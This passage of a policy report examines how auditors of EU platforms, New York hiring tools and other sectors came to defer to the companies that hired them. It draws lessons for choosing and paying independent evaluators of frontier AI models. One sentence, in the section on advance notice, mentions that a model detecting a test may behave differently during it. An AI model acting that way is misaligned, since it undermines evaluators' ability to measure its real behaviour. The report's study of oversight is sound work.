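An Illinois auditor will be able to compare a developer's promises with the developer's records, much as a platform auditor does when checking notices. An IVO judging whether safeguards are adequate will have a task more like auditing compliance with Articles 34 and 35. The platform audits suggest that an assessor paid by the company may readily report a missed deadline but avoid saying that a risk is too high.

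#### Leaving the standard to the client

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) attributes the shortcomings to auditors avoiding interpretation of the law. EY's report on Facebook mostly copied the wording of the DSA as its standard and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For instance, Facebook defined handling a complaint in a "timely" way as handling it within 72 hours. In its agreement with Meta, EY had ruled out giving opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate.

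Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can miss failures that users notice. The DSA requires platforms to offer feeds that do not rely on profiling. Campaigners pointed out that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice, so users had to keep making it. The auditor did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had never worked out what a real choice would require.

Holznagel also criticised the limited testing. Auditors described some tests only vaguely and apparently did not run large ones, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content to see how it responded. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. An AI auditor that copied this disclaimer would give no opinion on the model itself.

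The auditors have a reasonable defence, because the duties were new, nobody had agreed what satisfied them, and the Commission's rules direct auditors to draw on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Holznagel replies that auditors can use a company's measurements without adopting its reading of the law. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act would make it easier for developers to get auditors to adopt their reading, because a compliance auditor checks a document that the developer wrote.

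*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how the 19 first-round audits verified the platforms' transparency practices. This should be easier than judging systemic risk, but the paper found similar and significant challenges there too.

#### The auditor that X replaced

Auditors were especially cautious about duties that the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their management of systemic risk. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding these opinions and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later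 disagreed with them.

FTI Consulting did not follow the coalition's advice. It gave X negative opinions on risk management while the Commission was investigating the same duties. It reported that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but failed to produce it.

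X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might reach different conclusions. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusions where the Commission was investigating. KPMG counted no negative opinions on individual duties for X in that round, but BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

Albert sees this as an attempt to start again with a more deferential auditor. X may have had other reasons. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, so X broke no rule by switching, but other auditors could see that the firm that had been hardest on its client had lost the work. The ban on result-based fees, which Illinois also has, did not prevent this.

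Other cases suggest the opposite. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Wikipedia kept its auditor and went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, although its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once, which can inflate that share. Pornhub kept its auditor, FTI, after a bad result. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has now found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Despite these findings, Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age checks.

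The Commission does enforce the DSA. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information and 15 investigations by January 2026. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties and continued to investigate X's risk management. But according to Albert, the Commission had not yet said whether auditors may skip duties that are under investigation, which left auditors free to keep skipping them.

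### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's maker normally hires the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company.

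The central measurement is simple. For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor works out the share of applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using a tool that has a low ratio as long as it publishes the result.

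Few employers posted audit reports or the notices they must give to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose output outweighs every other factor or overrides human conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the tool isn't. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no tool.

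Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. The interviewees reported great difficulty in getting data from employers and from the companies that make the tools, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors had little bargaining power, since a client that disliked their terms could often decide it did not need an audit.

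The city did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right office. The department had found one apparent breach among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

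Frontier developers will have less room to exempt themselves than New York employers do. Computing power and revenue are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relied on a score, and the largest laboratories are well known. The closest equivalent is the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models, which developers also apply to themselves. But a signatory has to justify its decision to the AI Office, whereas a New York employer can keep its reasoning private.

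### How far the evidence applies to AI

Frontier AI differs from all three fields, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

| | Gujarat | EU platforms | New York City | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 473 plants in the experiment | 23 services in the second round | Unknown, because employers judge whether they are covered | About five in the United States |
| Measurement | Repeatable readings against a legal limit | Clear for notices and deadlines, vague for systemic risk | A fixed ratio with no pass mark | Clear for a promised test, unsettled for acceptable risk |
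| What outsiders can check | Little without entering the plant | How the service behaves, but not its internal records | Published audits, but not which employers use a tool | Released models, but not internal ones |
| Regulator's response | Severe for the worst polluters | Investigations and fines, but silence on skipped duties | Two complaints and one apparent breach found | No American audits yet |

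#### Few buyers

With so few developers, it would be hard to police AI assessors the way Gujarat policed its pollution auditors. In 2009, 163 plants in Gujarat's new system filed reports. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, and each visit had a 20% chance of a repeat measurement. That meant roughly 100 repeat visits a year, enough to reveal which auditors consistently reported too little pollution. At the same rate, five developers with one audit each would produce one repeat a year. A regulator would need many years to tell a lenient assessor from an unlucky one, so it would have to repeat most AI assessments to learn as much as Gujarat did.

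A small market could also help assessors. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, even when the companies they judge hire them. An AI assessment also attracts far more attention than a report on a textile plant, and METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic are consistent with an assessor protecting its reputation. But Duflo and colleagues add that concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. The platform audits raise a similar doubt, since it was the firms with the most valuable names that withheld their opinions.

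#### No correct answer to compare with

Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because two competent people who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one may have been careless, or they may have used different prompts, tools or experts, and nobody has a true reading to check their results against.

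Professionals in AI assurance do not expect standards to solve this quickly. In a separate study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 of them, who broadly agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge but disagreed about how to apply it. Some welcomed standards for their consistency, while others said standards limit what an assessor looks at. The platform auditors narrowed their work in a similar way by looking only at documents.

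Some questions in an AI audit do have correct answers. A second auditor can check whether a developer ran a test on the date it claimed, or whether a published score matches the log. Repeating checks and paying auditors for accuracy could work for these questions, as they did in Gujarat, but would help much less with judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

New York's audit law produced few published audits because employers could decide that they were exempt and hardly anyone checked. This happened even though the law uses a clear measurement, the impact ratio, which is easier to calculate than almost anything in frontier AI.

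#### Secrecy and preparation

False readings in Gujarat went undetected until the colleges visited the plants and repeated the measurements with the same equipment. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that the public information about today's AI assessments rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. But a second AI assessor would need access to the same internal model, records and staff as the first, and the developer controls all of them.

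Advance notice is a problem for both factory audits and AI assessments. Plants knew when their auditor would visit and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. A developer can also prepare for a scheduled assessment, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it even if no one at the company intends this. Unannounced visits solved much of the problem for factories. A surprise assessment of a model would be harder to arrange, because the assessor usually needs the developer's engineers to set up access.

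#### What happens after a bad report

Gujarat's plants responded to honest audits when they feared a severe penalty. In New York, an employer faces a fine of at most $1,500 per violation and little chance of a visit, so an auditor's findings matter little. Illinois falls between the two. Its fines are larger but still small for the companies concerned, and the state will receive a redacted report. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Gujarat's system, because a developer would know that an official had the full report and could restrict a dangerous model.

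A regulator's investigation can also weaken an audit. Platform auditors cited the Commission's investigations as a reason to withhold their opinions, and an AI assessor could do the same if officials were already investigating a developer after a serious incident. None of the AI rules expressly forbids this, though the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to certify that their reports left out nothing material.

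OpenAI will soon have to hire a platform auditor too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* says OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, and that the new duties include a yearly independent audit. The audit will cover the DSA's systemic risks, such as illegal content and harm to minors, but not the catastrophic risks in the frontier AI laws. OpenAI will choose the auditor, and it can see from the first two rounds of audits which firms withheld their opinions and which one X replaced.

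## Ways of taking selection or payment out of the developer's hands

OpenAI will both choose its platform auditor and pay the auditor's fee. A law can take away either power without the other. Control over payment matters most for assessors that need the money, but control over selection affects even an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees from developers but has inside access only to companies that invite it.

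Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Funding these evaluators from a different source would not relieve that pressure if the developer still decided whom to let in.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Example |
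|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays arrangement | Developer | Developer | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Assignment from a qualified pool | Regulator or public board | Developer at a set fee, or a fund | Gujarat's factories; a 2010 US Senate plan for credit ratings |
| Levy or pooled funding alone | Developer | All developers or the government | Anthropic's policy framework |
| Fund that also selects | The fund | All developers, through the fund | A proposed AI Assessment Fund |
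| Fixed terms and rotation | Developer, but less often | Developer | Company audits in the EU |
| Board appointment | Independent directors of the developer | Developer | Listed companies in the US |
| Public evaluation | Government | Mostly the public | Article 92 of the EU AI Act |

### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator can vet assessors in advance and assign one to each assessment, either at random or in rotation. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest under a system that combined random assignment with central payment and repeat measurements.

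An evaluator assigned by a regulator can report a bad result without losing next year's work, because the developer doesn't award that work. It can also refuse bad terms more safely. If it quits because the developer withholds its test logs, the developer has to ask the regulator for a replacement, and the regulator will want to know why the first evaluator left. A developer that hires and pays its own evaluator would look for someone less demanding instead.

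A regulator running a lottery can draw only from evaluators qualified in the risk concerned. This meets the usual objection that a lottery would match evaluators badly, for example by sending specialists in deception to test for biological weapons risks. For some risks, though, only one or two evaluators may be qualified, and the draw would then often pick the one the developer would have chosen anyway. Assignment would still strengthen that evaluator's position, because the developer could not drop it for being critical.

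Developers have a stronger complaint about security, because they would have to open unreleased models to people they did not pick. A regulator could admit only evaluators with good security to the pool, and let a developer object to a particular evaluator for stated reasons, such as a past leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes further protections, including showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises, and using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. These protections would work equally well whoever chose the evaluator.

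The regulator would also have to define what the evaluator assesses. If the developer set the questions, it would keep part of its power even when the regulator chose the evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology identifies eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective, and describes assessing AI systems well as an open technical and policy challenge.

### The credit-rating board that the US Senate approved

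The United States came close to adopting assignment for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

Senators Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, proposed taking the choice of credit rating agency away from the banks. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to add their plan to its financial reform bill. Under the plan, a new board with a majority of investors, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would have chosen the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. The board would have considered assigning agencies by lottery or rotation and taken account of each agency's capacity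 and past performance.

The banks would still have paid, and they could have bought additional ratings from agencies of their own choice. The plan guaranteed that at least one rating would come from an agency the bank had not chosen. An agency could have refused an assignment by explaining its reasons to the board in writing. A similar rule for AI would let an evaluator put a developer's unreasonable terms on an official record.

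House and Senate negotiators removed the board from the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act. They told the SEC to study the subject for two years and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The Senate plan would be the default unless the SEC found a better one. SEC staff delivered the study in December 2012 and recommended a public roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. In 2014 the SEC tightened other rules for rating agencies but did not create an assignment system.

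Critics had argued that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well, that the board might assign a security to an agency that knew little about it, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as approved by the government. Supporters could reply that the board would have favoured accurate agencies. The SEC never had to decide who was right, because the law allowed it not to create the system. An AI law that required a regulator to consider assignment could also result in no assignment system.

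An AI board would also find it harder to reward accuracy than a board overseeing credit ratings would. Investors eventually learn whether a rated security defaults, but an AI board might wait many years without learning whether an evaluator had judged the risk of a catastrophe correctly, and it would have only about five American developers to learn from.

### Levies and pooled funds

A levy moves payment away from the individual developer. Listed companies in the United States pay one to support the PCAOB, the body that oversees their auditors, but it funds inspections of auditors, and each company still pays for its own audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor would risk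 more by being lenient.

A levy could instead pay for the assessments themselves. The most detailed version comes from Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, whose July 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press would create an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI:

contribution = 0.0005 × capital spending

They put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year. Five companies at the bottom of that range would pay a total of nearly $50 million a year. At $1 million per assessment, as in the earlier worked example, the fund could pay for nearly 50 assessments.

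The fund would both select and pay assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this arrangement would also ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. An evaluator could therefore publish a critical report and still be paid for its next job, possibly at the same company.

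The plan is voluntary, however, and would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. A developer that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing, and the administrators would know this when making later choices. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

Anthropic has endorsed a smaller change. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, the company asks governments in its June framework to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't have to depend financially on any one developer. But the framework would also have each developer "engage" a qualified evaluator, which seems to leave the choice with the developer.

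How much a levy-funded pool would help evaluators depends on how it paid them. If it paid for each engagement, a developer could still cut off a critical evaluator's income by no longer inviting it. If it gave fixed yearly grants, an evaluator could lose an invitation and still keep its staff. METR's donors already give it this kind of protection, so a levy would do more for evaluators that now rely on fees.

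*Frontier AI Auditing* considers several other payers, including insurers and the businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. It recommends more research rather than any one option, because there is little evidence on how well each performs, but says insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer that must pay claims has a financial reason to learn the true risk, but one that limits its payout to $100 million has little reason to study a disaster that would cost $10 billion. Koivula and Tlaie similarly warn that AI's potential harms are more global and systemic than the car accidents insurers are used to.

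A single fund also carries a risk for evaluators, since any that quarrelled with it might have no paying client left. Today, an evaluator that quarrels with one developer can approach the others. Published selection criteria, a right of appeal and continued support from donors would each reduce the risk.

Public or pooled buyers can also be slow. The EU Code suggests that evaluators get at least 20 business days for testing. A six-month tender before each test would delay releases or leave models untested. A fund could avoid this by approving evaluators and agreeing prices once a year, then calling on one within days. The fund would still have to pay some evaluators to keep staff free, since developers don't always know their release dates far in advance.

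### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

Rotation lets the developer choose its evaluator but limits how long it can keep the same one. In the EU, auditors normally have to give up a listed client after ten years, although countries can allow longer terms if the company holds a tender. EU law also lets companies dismiss an auditor only on "proper grounds", which do not include disagreements over accounting treatment or audit procedures.

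The protection from dismissal would probably help an AI auditor more than the rotation would. Suppose an auditor has a three-year term and makes $200,000 in profit each year. Under the Illinois rules, the developer could dismiss it after a critical first report, and it would lose $400,000 in profit over the remaining two years. With a protected term, the auditor would keep that profit whatever it reported. It could also refuse to shorten a test without being replaced.

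In the third year the auditor would start looking for its next client, and the other frontier developers would probably have heard how demanding it was. A fixed term therefore works better if someone other than a developer makes the next appointment. Koivula and Tlaie combine the two by having the fund choose and rotate assessors.

The case against rotation is that new auditors know less about the company. The PCAOB asked in 2011 whether American companies should have to change audit firms regularly, and met strong opposition from companies and auditors. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. American law requires only that the lead partner on an audit change every five years, which lets the audit firm stay and keep what it has learned.

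This compromise would suit AI, where an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's internal systems. For some risks, full rotation may not be possible yet, because no second specialist exists to take over. Protection from dismissal avoids these problems, but someone must decide whether a developer had good cause to dismiss its evaluator. If a developer accused its evaluator of mishandling secrets, a regulator would need to settle the dispute quickly, since the evaluator could hardly keep working inside the company during a long court case.

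Disclosure is a weaker protection but easier to run. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and report any recent disagreements with the departing firm. That firm must then write to the SEC saying whether it agrees with the company's account. The company can still switch to a more lenient auditor, but investors will know what the disagreements were about. Illinois could have copied this rule for AI audits without taking any choice away from developers.

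### Appointment by independent directors

Before 2002, the executives of an American company often chose the auditor who checked their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made a committee of the board directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. The committee's members must be independent, which means they cannot take consulting fees from the company.

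The company still pays the auditor, and the auditor wants to keep the client, but the manager whose work the auditor criticises no longer decides whether to rehire it. At a frontier developer, an evaluator that disagreed with the head of safety could take its finding to the directors. It could also refuse a manager's request to drop the finding without necessarily losing the contract.

The White House accord calls for an independent board committee, but the signatories' deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before their target date for having the committees in operation. Some companies may already have suitable directors, but at others, management could choose the auditor before the committee starts work.

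A deeper problem with relying on directors is that they are there to protect the company's investors. False accounts mainly harm those investors, but a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm outsiders. Directors who honestly served shareholders could therefore prefer a quick, lenient assessor if a stricter one would delay a profitable model. A law could give the committee an explicit duty to the public or reserve seats for people the company did not nominate. Without such changes, the committee would protect an evaluator from the developer's managers much better than from the developer's commercial interests.

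Having the developer's audit committee choose the assessor would probably be the easiest of these designs to adopt, because developers would keep control of their secrets and listed companies already have audit committees that know how to hire assessors. It could also start before any regulator had built a pool of qualified assessors.

### Public evaluators and Article 92

Article 92 of the EU AI Act takes both the selection and the payment of evaluators out of the developer's hands. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined under the Act.

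An expert appointed this way has no contract with the developer to lose. The findings go to the Commission, and the developer cannot veto them. The expert can also report obstruction by the developer to a body that can impose the fine. METR had none of these protections at Anthropic, although its team probably learned more from months among the company's staff than an expert could by testing a model from outside.

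Some of the experts may come from the AI Act's scientific panel. The Next Web reports that the panel was set up on 1 June with 60 members. It can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that presents a concrete risk across the EU, after which the Commission can investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel therefore gives experts a way to start an inquiry without the invitation an ordinary evaluator needs.

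The panel's membership rules could make it harder to match experts to models. At least 80% of members must come from the EU and its close European partners, and no country may have more than three. The panel can therefore include at most three Americans, although most frontier developers and many specialist evaluators are in the United States. The Commission can reduce this problem by appointing experts from outside the panel, but they must be independent of every AI provider.

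The experts will also need computing power, and The Next Web points out that the rules for the panel don't specify who pays for it. In the investigation of OpenAI's agents described earlier, OpenAI supplied the credits. If the Commission's experts had to rely on a developer's free credits, they would still need the developer's help to finish the job, despite their official appointment.

Article 92 allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't require it to test every model. A developer can expect to release many models without having them evaluated by one of these experts. The possibility of an investigation may still help ordinary evaluators, because a developer that hires a weak one risks a second evaluation that it doesn't control.

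Public evaluation also makes the government the client, and officials might want a lenient report on a national champion or a harsh one on a company that had angered them. In the United States, the administration that would receive an evaluator's findings has also restricted Anthropic's models and declined to publish its evaluation framework. A public evaluator whose budget depends on such officials may be as cautious with them as private evaluators are with developers.

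Governments can reduce political pressure on evaluators by giving them fixed terms and a right to publish, and by having one official appoint them and another act on their findings. Evaluators in several countries could also test the same model, so that no single government controlled the result. Political pressure would remain a risk, but a government and a developer will often want different results, and an evaluator that answers to the government would at least be independent of the developer.

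### What California enacted

Early versions of California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate to create a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Later versions replaced this plan with a new public body for AI assessment, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which the state then dropped.

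By June 2026 the proposed commission had seven seats, including two for AI businesses and one each for an academic, civil society and workers. It would have written standards for assessments and criteria for recognising IVOs. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested adding staff or working groups.

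Legislators removed the commission from SB 813 but kept the working groups. The signed law gives a smaller set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". Even the commission would have set standards for assessors without assigning assessors to developers.

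AB 1405, which became law on the same day, sets stricter rules on who may work as an auditor. From 2029, it forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors cannot review their own work, and anyone who was responsible for a system at a developer must wait 12 months after leaving before auditing it.

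An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators weakened this rule, and the final law bars auditors only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report, but the law makes it easier for auditors to report problems. Each report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, so an auditor can tell a developer that the law requires the report to mention a missing test log. Employees of an audit firm can also report their employer's misconduct to the state without punishment. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's own rules instead, which makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the field than for specialist evaluators.

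Registration could also be expensive. In August 2025, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If 50 auditors shared a cost of $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a non-profit with 20 employees. The agency could charge less if legislators covered part of the cost.

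Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready. Neither law takes away OpenAI's choice of assessor, so the company gave up little control by supporting them.

California may go further. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, examines how to put the state's frontier AI law into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims, and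 concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

Evaluators with no ties to developers or government will be hard to find. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. A regulator that assigned evaluators would draw on the same small group, and would need clear rules on how recently someone could have worked for a developer.

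Virginia is also considering licensing AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a law passed this year requires a legislative commission to study the idea and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027. A licence or register does not by itself stop developers from choosing or paying their assessors, but it gives a state the list of qualified assessors it would need before it could assign one to a developer.
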